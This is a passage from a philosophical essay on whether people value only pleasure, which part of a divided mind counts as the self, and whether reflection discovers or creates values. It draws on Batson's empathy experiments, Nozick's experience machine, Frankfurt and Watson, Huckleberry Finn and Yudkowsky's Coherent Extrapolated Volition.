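People who leave the room no longer have to watch Elaine, but they may still feel guilty. Batson's group therefore gave some people an excuse not to help, by showing them that most of those asked before them had refused. People who felt little empathy helped much less with this excuse, while people who felt a lot helped almost as often as without it. In another experiment, people who felt empathy for a lonely student still offered to spend time with her when nobody would know if they refused, which counts against fear of disapproval as their motive.

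People might also help for the satisfaction of having helped. In that case, they should be disappointed if the problem goes away without them. Batson's group told some participants that the person they were about to rescue from shocks would not get any after all, and those who felt empathy were about as pleased as if they had prevented the shocks themselves.

To test whether people who felt empathy wanted the pleasure of hearing good news, the researchers offered people a choice between an update on someone in need and an interview with someone else. They told some people that the person in need had a 20% chance of having improved, and others 50% or 80%. People hoping to share in her happiness should be keener on the update when the odds are better, but those who felt empathy showed no such pattern.

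The results for sadness are more mixed. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who doubted Batson's conclusion, suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. In 1987 his group gave people a pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to improve it. Among people who felt empathy, those told this helped less. Batson's group replied with experiments in which people expected something else to cheer them up shortly, and found that those who felt empathy helped anyway. Batson's group suspected that the talk of a pill had distracted people from the person in need, which could explain both results.

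Philosophers have been more cautious than Batson about what this proves. In *Altruism* (2010), Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder argue that neither side has made a convincing case from evolution. They are much more hopeful about social psychology, but still consider its evidence inconclusive. One reason is that a student may expect to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving, so leaving may not seem like an escape. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some people to believe they would soon forget the person in need. Among people who felt empathy, those who expected to forget helped just as much as those who didn't.

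The experiments also remove one possible benefit of helping at a time. A student who can leave without being blamed may still dread the guilt, and a student with an excuse may still hope to feel proud. If students helped for a different benefit in each experiment, every result could be compatible with hedonism. This gap is real, but a hedonist who relies on it has to explain why the remaining benefit was always large enough to make up for the one the researchers had removed, and why this happened only in people who felt empathy.

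Perhaps people learn to care about others because adults reward them for it. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children as young as 14 months will help an adult who seems to need it, which is very young to have learned that kindness is rewarded. Joshua May notes that one could still claim children are born believing this.

### Helping someone who feels like oneself

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) conceded that Batson's hypothesis had survived repeated challenges and then raised a new one. The conditions that produce empathy, such as similarity and imagining another person's feelings, may also make people see something of themselves in the other person. If so, people who help others may really be helping themselves.

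The researchers asked students to imagine that a landlord had evicted a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative, and to say how much they would do to help. The students also rated their "oneness" with that person, partly by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Students who felt more empathy were more willing to help, but once the researchers took oneness into account, empathy predicted only the most trivial help.

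These emergencies were imaginary, and people tend to feel both more empathy and more oneness with a sister than with a stranger, so the two are hard to separate statistically. When Batson's group measured both in people who had a chance to help a stranger presented as real, they found no sign that oneness explained the effect of empathy. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a much larger online experiment, with their analysis registered in advance. Empathy predicted how supportive a message people wrote to someone in distress, and oneness did not. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to stay objective reduced their empathy, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not clearly increase it. Some earlier experiments may therefore have compared normal empathy with suppressed empathy. The 2018 experiment also didn't repeat the test of letting people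 leave.

The idea of oneness is also hard to state in a way that supports egoism. Whether a desire is egoistic depends on whom the person believes she is helping. May describes a man, John, who sees someone in a mirror with his hair on fire and wants to help, without realising that he is looking at himself. John wants to help someone else, even though he is the one who would benefit. Students who volunteer to take Elaine's shocks likewise know that she is a separate person and that they will feel the pain instead of her.

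Even if oneness did explain helping, hedonism would not follow. A mother who regards her son as part of herself may want him to have a home, and her wish is about where he lives, not how she feels. A counterexample to hedonism also doesn't have to involve kindness. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose great desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral, and who might provide for it in his will. He won't be alive to enjoy it, so a hedonist would have to say that he wants the pleasure of looking forward to it.

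### The experience machine

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that offers people all the pleasure they could want and nothing else. Users can have any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back, and they don't remember plugging in. Philosophers mostly use the machine to ask whether pleasure is all that makes a life good for the person living it. But a person's response to the offer is also evidence of what they want, since someone who wanted only pleasure should accept.

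Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants declined in a study by Dan Weijers and 71% in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

People's reasons for refusing matter as much as how many refused. In Nozick's original version, users come out of the machine every two years to choose new experiences. In Weijers's study, 9% of those who refused said, roughly, that coming out would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason. About a third ignored part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities, and in a later study a philosopher who refused said his girlfriend would be sad.

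The encyclopedia treats moral reasons like these as a distortion, because Nozick's question concerns only what is good for the person who plugs in. But these reasons are some of the best evidence of what people want. The man with the girlfriend knows that he would never find out she was sad, and that the machine would spare him any guilt. He still objects to her being sad, whether or not he would feel anything about it.

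Matthew Silverstein argues that even such refusals come from a desire for pleasure, because pleasure determines how all desires form. But pleasure could shape a desire without being its object, as Garson's reinforcement hedonism allows. The encyclopedia suggests more modestly that people may refuse partly because the thought of plugging in is distressing, just as some people avoid the dentist even though going would do them good. This leaves Lincoln's problem unsolved, because the man's distress at the thought of leaving his girlfriend needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that he cares about her.

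### Finding out that one is already inside

A more serious doubt is whether people refuse because they value reality or because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to decide whether to leave it. Only 13% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison wanted to leave. (The encyclopedia gives this figure without mentioning the prison, which makes people seem less interested in reality than they were.) Half of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco wanted to leave, as did 54% of those told nothing about their real lives. This last figure fell to 41% in a follow-up that described life outside as nothing like the life they knew.

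If people cared above all about reality, most of them should have left. De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they had, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also points to a dislike of risk. This explains well why the answers change so much with the starting point, but it supports hedonism less than it seems to. Half of the students turned down a life of luxury in Monaco, which is a strange choice for someone who wants only to feel good. Some probably stayed because leaving meant losing everyone they knew, and wanting to keep one's friends is no more hedonistic than wanting to live in reality.

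Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking them to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine. 55% chose the machine, compared with about 16% for Nozick's original story. But only about 12 points of that difference came from the stranger's divided past. About 12 more came from choosing for someone else, and about 16 from rewording the story to remove distractions. People may also recommend things to a stranger that they wouldn't want for themselves.

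Some people still seem to care about contact with the world. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves their view of the world intact, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. Nearly half still refused, perhaps because they want their feelings to suit what is happening, as a widower might not want to feel wonderful at his wife's funeral.

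All these answers are about a choice nobody has had to make. People may be wrong about what they would do if the machine really existed, and they may give the answer that makes them look less shallow.

### Choosing the washing-up

Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues studied people's real choices in *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016). They used a French phone app that asked people at random moments what they were doing and how happy they were, from 0 to 100. More than 60,000 people took part, and the main analysis covers the 28,212 who answered at least twice within 12 hours.

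The researchers' results suggest that people use good moods to get unpleasant things done. A few hours after being in a bad mood, people were more likely to be playing sport, chatting or out in nature, which tended to raise their mood. A few hours after being in a good mood, they were more likely to be working, queuing or doing housework, which tended to lower it. The results fitted this pattern better than two alternatives. If people improved their mood whenever their duties allowed, their mood should not have predicted what they did next. If they pursued pleasure when they felt very good or very bad, they should have done their chores in between.

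The differences were modest for chores. On a Sunday, someone with a morning mood score of 90 had a 5.64% chance of doing housework that afternoon, compared with 4.43% for someone who had scored 10. The difference was larger for being out in nature, with a 2.08% chance for the person who had scored 90 and 4.32% for the one who had scored 10. Work and housework also depended much more on the day and the hour than on mood, as one would expect of things people often have to do.

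However, the pattern that Taquet and colleagues found may be partly or wholly a product of their method, which compares people whose later moods were the same. Suppose two women both score 60 at three in the afternoon, but one scored 80 that morning and the other 40. The first woman's mood has fallen, and that may well be because she is doing the washing-up. She is therefore more likely to be doing chores even if her morning mood had no effect on what she chose. In related data from the same app, about whether unhappy people seek company, removing the adjustment for later mood reverses the direction of the effect.

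If it is genuine, it counts only against the idea that people always do whatever will feel best in the next few hours, which hardly anyone believes. A hedonist who takes a longer view will wash up today to avoid a disgusting kitchen tomorrow.

### Pleasure on demand

A few people may already have something like a pleasure machine. Some meditators learn to enter jhanas, states of deep concentration that can be intensely pleasant, but many of them spend little time in these states. Asked why, one said that pure bliss became stale after a while and that the effort could go into something more meaningful. Another person described finding a mental trick for feeling happy, then using it so little that they forgot how it worked.

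These reports are some evidence, but weak. They come from a handful of people, and meditators who do spend all day in bliss may be less inclined to write about it. Years of meditation probably also attract people who wanted more than pleasure to begin with. A hedonist would also accept staleness and effort as reasons to forgo bliss, so only the remark about meaning suggests an aim besides pleasure. And because people can like something without wanting it, a meditator might not seek a pleasure even if there was nothing he wanted more. A better test would be a bliss that took no effort and never faded.

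### What is left of hedonism

The simple theory, that people consciously choose whatever they expect to feel best, fares worst. Many people say they want other things, and they often act accordingly even when they have an easier way to feel better, as Elaine's observers did when they could have gone home.

People may still be aiming at their own pleasure unconsciously. Pleasure could also sustain people's wants without being what they want, which would fit nearly all the evidence here. Or it could be one terminal value among several, since a person can care about both her own comfort and Elaine. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only terminal value has to find a hidden benefit in each case where people passed up the obvious one. Batson's critics have not shown that any single benefit explains his results, but his experiments have not ruled out every combination of benefits.

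## Which subsystem counts as the self?

A student who cares about both her own comfort and Elaine could still wonder whether both concerns are really hers, or whether one belongs only to a part of her. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, makes this question more precise with an imaginary agent. Dai meant the agent as a test for people who hope to extract someone's preferences and put them into a consistent form.

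The agent's mind has two parts. The hidden part, or "master", wants health, sex, status and power, but it can't move the body. The conscious part, or "slave", decides what to do and say. The hidden part controls the conscious part by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing its terminal values. For example, the hidden part might make the conscious part obsessed with number theory so that the agent becomes a respected mathematician. If politics later offers a better route to status, the conscious part will suddenly find mathematics pointless, without knowing why.

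This would explain some familiar behaviour. The agent can honestly say that it loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part that speaks doesn't know about the plan to gain status. It can seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and then lose its altruism once it has power. It wants pleasure but doesn't want its brain wired for constant pleasure, because the hidden part has made it averse to a life with little chance of sex or status.

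The model is doubtful as a description of real people, since there is little evidence that they contain a hidden planner. One commenter pointed out that if such a planner could turn off pain at will, torture wouldn't hurt. But the model is a useful test, because it is hard to say what the agent as a whole wants even though we know exactly what each part wants.

### Reading the agent's preferences

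One option is to treat the agent as a single individual. Its terminal values are then health, sex, status and power, and its love of number theory is only instrumental, like the task of a subroutine in a larger program. But the agent's hidden part is not conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part could also rebel during an altruistic phase by building a powerful AI to help everyone and switching it on before the hidden part could remove the altruism.

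Another option is to count only the conscious part's preferences. But these keep changing, so anyone who recorded them would find an interest in number theory one year and in politics the next. Wei Dai thinks the answer shouldn't depend on chance in this way. A commenter disagreed, because chance also partly determines whom people fall in love with, and people don't usually think this makes their love less important.

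Fixing the conscious part's values as they are at one moment could also prevent it from growing up. Another commenter imagined doing this to a boy who cares about sweets and video games and thinks girls are icky. Someone replied that growing out of such values may be good for the adult but is a disaster for the boy he used to be.

The remaining option is to treat the two parts as if they were separate people and find a compromise between them. Wei Dai attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson and admits not understanding the reasons for it. Hanson answered that the conscious part could adopt values closer to those of the hidden part, so the hidden part would have to change them less often. This would reduce internal conflict, but it might make the person less attractive to others, who prefer allies with sincere and noble aims.

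Jeff Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* gives a clearer reason to compromise. It describes someone with a "work self", who values career a bit more than family, and a "family self", who values family a bit more than career. They share one life, so each needs the other's cooperation. It can help them to agree on a policy and think of it as what "I" want. The family self, which would rather leave for work at ten, may leave at nine because "I" care equally about work and family. On some mornings it may stay in bed anyway, and think that "part of me" has more reason to leave at ten even though "I" have more reason to leave at nine.

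This seems a sensible way for two parts to coexist, but it leaves open how much weight each should get. Sebo thinks people work out what "I" want partly by asking what they are like on average. If this person took a second job and spent more hours as the work self, the average would probably move towards that self, even though neither self had changed its mind. The two selves also take turns being in charge, so each can argue its own case. Wei Dai's hidden part can't, because the conscious part controls everything the agent says.

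### Wanting to have a desire

Many philosophers have looked for something that would make one side of a conflict more truly the person's own. Harry Frankfurt made an influential proposal in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, but not want to take the drug or have the craving move him to act. If someone does want a desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

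Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. This is why he can say that the craving moves him against his will, although it is in his own head. The second addict may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", and thinks all animals and very young children are wantons. The third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded, so he has made the craving his own.

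On this view, a person sides with a desire by wanting it to be effective. Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just one more desire. If the addict's craving conflicts with his wish to refrain, a wish about which should prevail only adds another desire to the conflict. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. We could require a third-order desire, but then we would need a fourth-order one, and so on.

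Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and thought a decisive commitment could end it. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants that second-order volition, he can say the question doesn't arise, because he has already made up his mind. Watson calls this arbitrary unless Frankfurt can explain why the commitment has special authority. If a commitment can have such authority, a person could also commit directly to working, without first forming a desire about a desire.

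The regress weakens Frankfurt's explanation more than his description of the unwilling addict, who does seem estranged from his craving. But a second-order desire can also be less a person's own than the desire it is about. A quiet teenager might want to enjoy parties only because her friends do, while her wish to stay home and read is entirely her own. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson uses the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* to raise a similar problem. They may want to have exactly the desires they have because the state has trained them to.

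### Judging something to be good

Watson proposes that people identify with what they value, which may differ from what they desire. He gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a good that other considerations outweigh, but he still wants to do it.

Watson distinguishes a person's "valuational system", which produces judgments about the best thing to do, from the "motivational system", which produces actions. People act freely to the extent that the two agree. Their values are the principles and ends they would describe, when calm and honest with themselves, as part of a good and defensible life.

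These values can include bodily pleasures. Watson mentions a report that H. G. Wells saw sex and the achievement of a world society as the two most important themes of his life. But moral feelings can fall outside a person's values. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty about ending her marriage, even though she no longer sees any good reason to stay in it. Watson would say that her guilt comes from her upbringing and that her judgment in favour of divorce reflects her values.

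This proposal stops the regress at a person's values as a whole. She can reject any one of them, but only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. If a person's values should take precedence over her desires, we need some reason to think she has judged correctly, and Piper finds that Watson doesn't provide one.

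Finding out what someone values is also difficult in practice. Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent plan of life. He also notes that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgment. For example, a man may decide at midnight that another drink is clearly worth it, though he thinks otherwise both before and afterwards. Watson trusts the calmer judgment, but the people in the choice blindness experiments were calm too, and many of them defended positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

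Even if we could identify a person's values, serving only those might not be good for the person. Jason Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) describes one approach to well-being, on which a life goes well when people realise the values they stably identify with. This approach doesn't treat every passing urge, such as wanting to knock down an icicle, as important. But it can neglect physical and emotional needs that aren't part of how people see themselves. For instance, a scholar might identify completely with her research and be miserable because she needs more sleep and company. Raibley therefore argues that it matters how well people's values fit their drives and emotional responses.

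### The part that acts for reasons

David Velleman thinks people can also feel estranged from their values. He argued in 1992 that the role of the agent must belong to something a person can't step back from while deciding what to do, and proposed that this is the desire to act for reasons. Someone who asks whether to give up this desire is looking for a reason, and so is still acting on it.

In one of Velleman's examples, two old friends meet to settle a minor disagreement, but one of them makes sharper and sharper replies until they part in anger. He later realises that weeks of grievances had already led him, unconsciously, to resolve to end the friendship. This resolution caused his remarks, but he didn't consider it and decide to act on it. Velleman thinks that is why it seems wrong to say that the man himself ended the friendship at that meeting.

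In *Self to Self* (2020), Velleman describes the part that governs action as a person's ability to understand the causes of her own behaviour. To act for a reason is to do something that would make sense given what one knows about oneself. For example, a woman who knows she is interested in jazz has a reason to go to nightclubs, because her interest would explain why she was there.

This may be a good account of what it takes to be an agent, but it doesn't help much when two sides of a person disagree. The woman with the free Friday evening knows that she has resolved to get fit and that she is lonely. Either going to the gym or seeing her friends would make sense for her.

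Velleman could say that the woman wants to act for the best reason, and that this desire favours one of the two sides. But people can stop caring about the best reason and still be agents, as when someone knows she should go to bed and keeps watching television. The desire to act for some reason or other is harder to lose and may be essential to being an agent, but it doesn't favour either side, because both of the woman's plans would satisfy it.

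### Huckleberry Finn

Watson and Velleman both favour a part of the mind that can reflect and give reasons. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains a well-known case in which that part is wrong. Huck, a white boy in the American South before the Civil War, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck sincerely believes that helping Jim is theft from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Two armed men hunting for escaped slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He can't bring himself to betray Jim and says he is white. Afterwards Huck feels ashamed because he believes he has done wrong.

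In 1974 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this episode to argue that people should sometimes let sympathy correct their principles. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his officers to overcome any human feeling that interfered with the mass murder of Jews. Himmler was acting on principle, and it would have been far better if his sympathy had won.

On Watson's theory, Huck's decision to protect Jim looks like the squash player's urge, because it goes against what Huck would say is right. Watson could reply that Huck's belief in slavery comes from his upbringing, like the woman's guilt about divorce. But she has rejected the belief behind her guilt, whereas Huck, if asked in a calm moment, would still say that returning Jim is the right thing to do.

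Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck's sympathy is a response to what he has noticed about Jim. On the raft, he has seen that Jim is kind and misses his family. Huck responds to him as a person, though he has no principle that requires it. His sympathy therefore reflects facts that he leaves out of his moral reasoning. In 1999, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed that a motive is more a person's own the better it fits with the rest of their personality, whether or not they endorse it. By this test, Huck's kindness could be more his own than the principles he recites.

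But feeling should not always win. A father may be so distressed by his daughter's crying that he wants to stop a nurse from vaccinating her. He should listen to the part of himself that knows about measles. Huck's sympathy is a better guide than his principles because it is right about Jim, while the father's is a worse one because it takes no account of the disease. In both cases we judge the motive by what it would lead the person to do, and we would reach the same verdict without knowing which part of the mind produced it.

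### What people call the true self

People seem to make the same kind of judgment when they talk about someone's "true self". In three experiments published in 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. People with different moral views therefore disagreed about which behaviour reflected the true self.

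In the last experiment, the researchers described a man whose beliefs conflicted with his feelings. In one version, he was a Christian who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. In the other, he believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to pick the attraction as his true self in the first version and the belief in the second. If people thought of the true self as a particular kind of mental state, they should have chosen either the feeling or the belief both times, but both groups tended to choose whichever side they approved of.

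Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that people in Colombia, Russia and Singapore also think of the true self as good, as do people with a low opinion of humanity in general. This belief is therefore probably not just a product of American optimism.

The experiments show how people use the idea of a true self, and someone could still argue that people really are good deep down. But the liberals and conservatives had read the same few sentences about the same man and had no other evidence about his mind, so their disagreement probably came largely from their own moral views. This is a reason to be suspicious when people say that a relative "isn't really himself" after he joins or leaves a church.

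### The player and the character

Kaj Sotala has suggested dividing the mind into a "player" and a "character" rather than into feeling and deliberation. He builds on Sarah Constantin's comparison of the mind to a video game with these two parts. The character is everything a person consciously experiences, including her emotions, tastes and sense of who she is. The player is a learning process that built the character and keeps changing it. Sotala thinks the player has changed the character when a new father finds that he cares about different things, or when a student tries several subjects and becomes fascinated by one.

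The player resembles Wei Dai's hidden part, except that it may not want anything. Sotala considers the idea that the player's aims are the person's real values, but is unsure whether it has any aims. It adjusts behaviour in response to reward, and has no concept of friendship or even survival. It may be as mistaken to say that the player values reward as to say that a neuron values firing.

Steven Byrnes, who compared the player roughly to the brain's innate circuits, asked why this should be a problem for the character. In his view, people can decide for themselves which values to act on. He added, half jokingly, that he was a character himself and didn't particularly care what the player wanted.

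Sotala replied with the example of a man who consciously wants the world to contain as much cheesecake as possible. The man generally feels unsafe, and part of his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. It unconsciously predicts that with enough cheesecake he would finally feel all right. An AI extracts his conscious values and fills the world with cheesecake. He feels no safer, and his theories about why cheesecake is so important begin to seem hollow.

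The example is a good reason not to take conscious wishes at face value, but it doesn't show that the man should side with the player. His wish for cheesecake depended on a false prediction, so it was instrumental even though he didn't know it. He could discover this and give up the wish because he himself wants to feel safe. Another commenter argued that unconscious coping strategies like this one are learned predictions, so they are more like the character than the process that trained it.

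Byrnes's answer works well for the mathematician who first studied to please her parents, since she now cares about proofs for their own sake and can ignore how her interest began. It works less well when the player is about to change the character. A young woman who doesn't want children may know she would probably love a child if she had one. Even if the character should side with itself, she still has to decide whether that means the character she is now or the one she would become.

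### Doubts that any part is the self

All of these proposals assume that some part of the mind has a better claim than the others to be the person. Buddhist philosophers have denied this for more than two thousand years. In one dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks King Milinda whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the yoke. The king says it is none of them, and that "chariot" is a name people use when the parts are together. Nagasena says the same is true of his own name. David Hume later reported that when he looked into his mind, he found heat, cold, love and hatred, but never a self that had them.

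Velleman also denies that "the self" refers to any one thing. When people try to be true to themselves, the self is their picture of their own personality. When they remember their childhood, the self is a past person whose experiences they can recall from the inside. When they act on their own decisions, the self is the part of them that understands what they are doing. He thinks philosophers who expect one thing to fill all these roles will end up confused. A woman whose picture of herself has fallen apart may say she no longer knows who she is, but nobody doubts that she is the same person as before.

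Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, argues that Velleman shouldn't have looked for an agent among the workings of the mind, and that we should instead recognise the agent's place in the world she lives in. Ordinary speech supports this view, since we say that the woman goes to the gym, not that her deliberative system does.

Readers have also disagreed about this from their own experience. Scott Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) extended Wei Dai's model, in which an unconscious part pursues selfish aims and a conscious part makes a good impression on others. One reader replied that she identified with her whole mind and had never felt split, although she was sometimes undecided about what to do. Another didn't think there was a separate conscious part, and saw conscious thought as a place where unconscious agents make deals. These reports can't settle the matter,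 since a mind divided in the way Alexander proposed might still feel undivided.

Values may not belong to any one part of the mind. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that human values are "diasystemic", meaning that each one consists of many elements spread across the mind. For example, a woman's friendship with a neighbour includes her memories of him, her habit of noticing him in the street before she notices anyone else, and skills she is used to exercising in his company. If the two drift apart, seeing him or doing something they used to do together may revive the friendship. If someone erased those memories, habits and skills and left only a warm feeling when she saw him, the feeling might soon fade.

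Benson-Tilsen extends the argument to liking blueberries. To like them, a person has to know what they are, and she learned this by seeing, picking and eating them. So her eyes and hands, or something that does the same job, help make it true that she likes blueberries.

This second example is less convincing, because something can be necessary for acquiring a value without being part of it. A woman who lost her hands could like blueberries as much as before. The friendship is a better example, because it is hard to say what would remain of a friendship without its memories and habits. Benson-Tilsen allows that a mind with a tidier design might store its values separately, and that even a person could write down that someone is a good friend and act on the note later.

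If human values are spread out in this way, many of them will involve both feeling and deliberation. Huck's loyalty to Jim is partly a feeling, but it also involves what he has learned about Jim and the plans they have made together. Giving one subsystem authority over the others would then be the wrong way to try to capture all of a person's values and nothing else. But the values could still conflict. Huck would have to choose between protecting Jim and doing what he believes is his duty, even if each involved his whole brain.

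### A fact or a decision?

One of Wei Dai's commenters argued that a complete physical description of the world would not include preferences. On this view, anyone who says what a brain prefers is interpreting it. Another replied that we know how to turn a utility function into a physical object, by building an AI that follows it. In principle, we could therefore work backwards from an object to its utility function, by comparing it with every machine that someone might build to follow one and seeing which it matches.

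A thermostat would be easy to match to a machine that follows a utility function, because it reliably brings a room to a particular temperature. People are much harder to match because they make mistakes. We would have to include machines that follow their utility functions badly, and then several different functions might fit the same person. For example, a man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and be bad at judging the odds, or he may want something to daydream about and be getting it cheaply.

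If the man lost interest when he learned the odds, he probably wanted the money, but if he already knew the odds and bought tickets anyway, he more likely wanted the daydreams. We can also find out whether a want lasts, whether it depends on a false belief, and how well it fits with the person's other wants. In principle, researchers could answer these questions without deciding which part of the person is the real one.

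Once we know all this, the remaining problem looks more like a decision about which wants to honour. A commenter on Wei Dai's post drew this conclusion and didn't see the need for an objectively correct way to extract the agent's preferences. He would side with the conscious part and weigh the hidden part's aims only as far as the conscious part cared about them.

Which subsystem counts as the self can also depend on why we're asking. Frankfurt thinks that the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug, even though he couldn't have resisted it, because he has made the craving his own. But a doctor deciding how to treat him might reasonably give weight to his health even if he doesn't, without having to believe that he has a hidden, healthier self.

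Even if we call this a decision, some answers are better than others. A helper who sided with the squash player's urge to injure his opponent would be making a terrible choice, whether or not there is a fact about which part of the player is his self. But if it is a decision, knowing more about the brain may not be enough to settle it. Later in Twain's novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and for a moment feels free of sin. Then he remembers their journey down the river. He says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears up the letter, without ever concluding that his sympathy is his true self or that his principles are mistaken.

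## Does reflection discover terminal values or create them?

Huck made his choice as a frightened boy who had heard all his life that slavery was right. Many philosophers would judge what was good for him by what he would have wanted if he had known more and had years to think it over. On their view, a divided person's real values are the ones she would hold if she were better informed, reasoned well and no longer contradicted herself.

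Henry Sidgwick suggested a theory of this kind in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed versions of it in the twentieth. Philosophers call these ideal-advisor theories because they are based on what an ideal version of a person would advise her. Railton's version concerns what the advisor would want the actual person to want, since the two have different needs. For example, a man lost in a strange town should buy a map, even though a version of him who knew every street would not need one.

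These theories explain how people can be wrong about what they want without appealing to a standard outside the person. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about ethics and AI, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Carlsmith also describes Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Alfred only lacks a fact, but Harriet may already know all the facts, so anyone who corrects her has to side with one of her desires against another.

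### Extrapolating Fred

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) turned the idea into a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

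Some extrapolations change Fred much more than telling him about a box does. Suppose he decides to kill Steve and says he wants to because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If this hope would grow stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

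Yudkowsky expected many cases to be less clear, and named three ways they could go wrong. "Spread" means nobody can predict the result, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means Fred contradicts himself, for instance by refusing a banana if he gets one and complaining if he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. The more distant a future self is, the less the AI should act on its recommendations, though it should still listen to that self's warnings.

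So the proposal allowed that some questions about Fred might not have a single answer. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred learned enough to design an AI, different possible future Freds would probably design different ones. He also acknowledges in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

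The same account considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask her to pick from all three at once, find out which she would enjoy most, or explain that her preferences go in a circle and ask what she wants done about it. If her answer depends on how the helper explains the circle, Arbital recommends going back to one of the simpler methods. This is sensible advice about pizza, where any of the toppings will do, but it would be less reassuring if the methods disagreed about whether she should have children.

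### Which better self?

Carlsmith is drawn to the view that idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for a person, but thinks it has a serious problem. A machine might have its goal, such as making paperclips, written in a particular place in its program, so engineers could give it more knowledge and check that the goal was still there. People have no such place in their heads, which is why we idealise their attitudes in the first place. If a person's values are whatever idealisation produces, we can't choose a way of idealising by checking that it leaves her values unchanged.

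For example, suppose a novel contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Must she read it to be fully informed? She would call the book brainwashing now, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes.

A test that ruled out any influence that would have worked whatever its message would exclude hypnosis, since a hypnotist can make people believe almost anything. But it would also exclude most people's love of the town they grew up in, because they would have loved a different town just as much, and few would give up the attachment for that reason. The test would also allow the novel's influence, since that depends on what the novel says.

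Full information might also require a mind that the person would hardly recognise as their own. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny moving mirrors that carry out computations no human could understand. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The enormous version says this would be a terrible mistake but can't explain why. It may have seen something precious, or its values may have become as alien as the paperclip machine's.

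Even if the person stayed recognisable, more facts might not resolve a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who holds three inconsistent views. He thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save his expensive suit, he feels free to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, and he accepts that distance makes no moral difference.

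Suppose Giovanni feels that he should give 2% of his income to distant children, while his principle implies 8%. He tries to make the two agree by correcting one at a time, and each correction closes three quarters of the gap.

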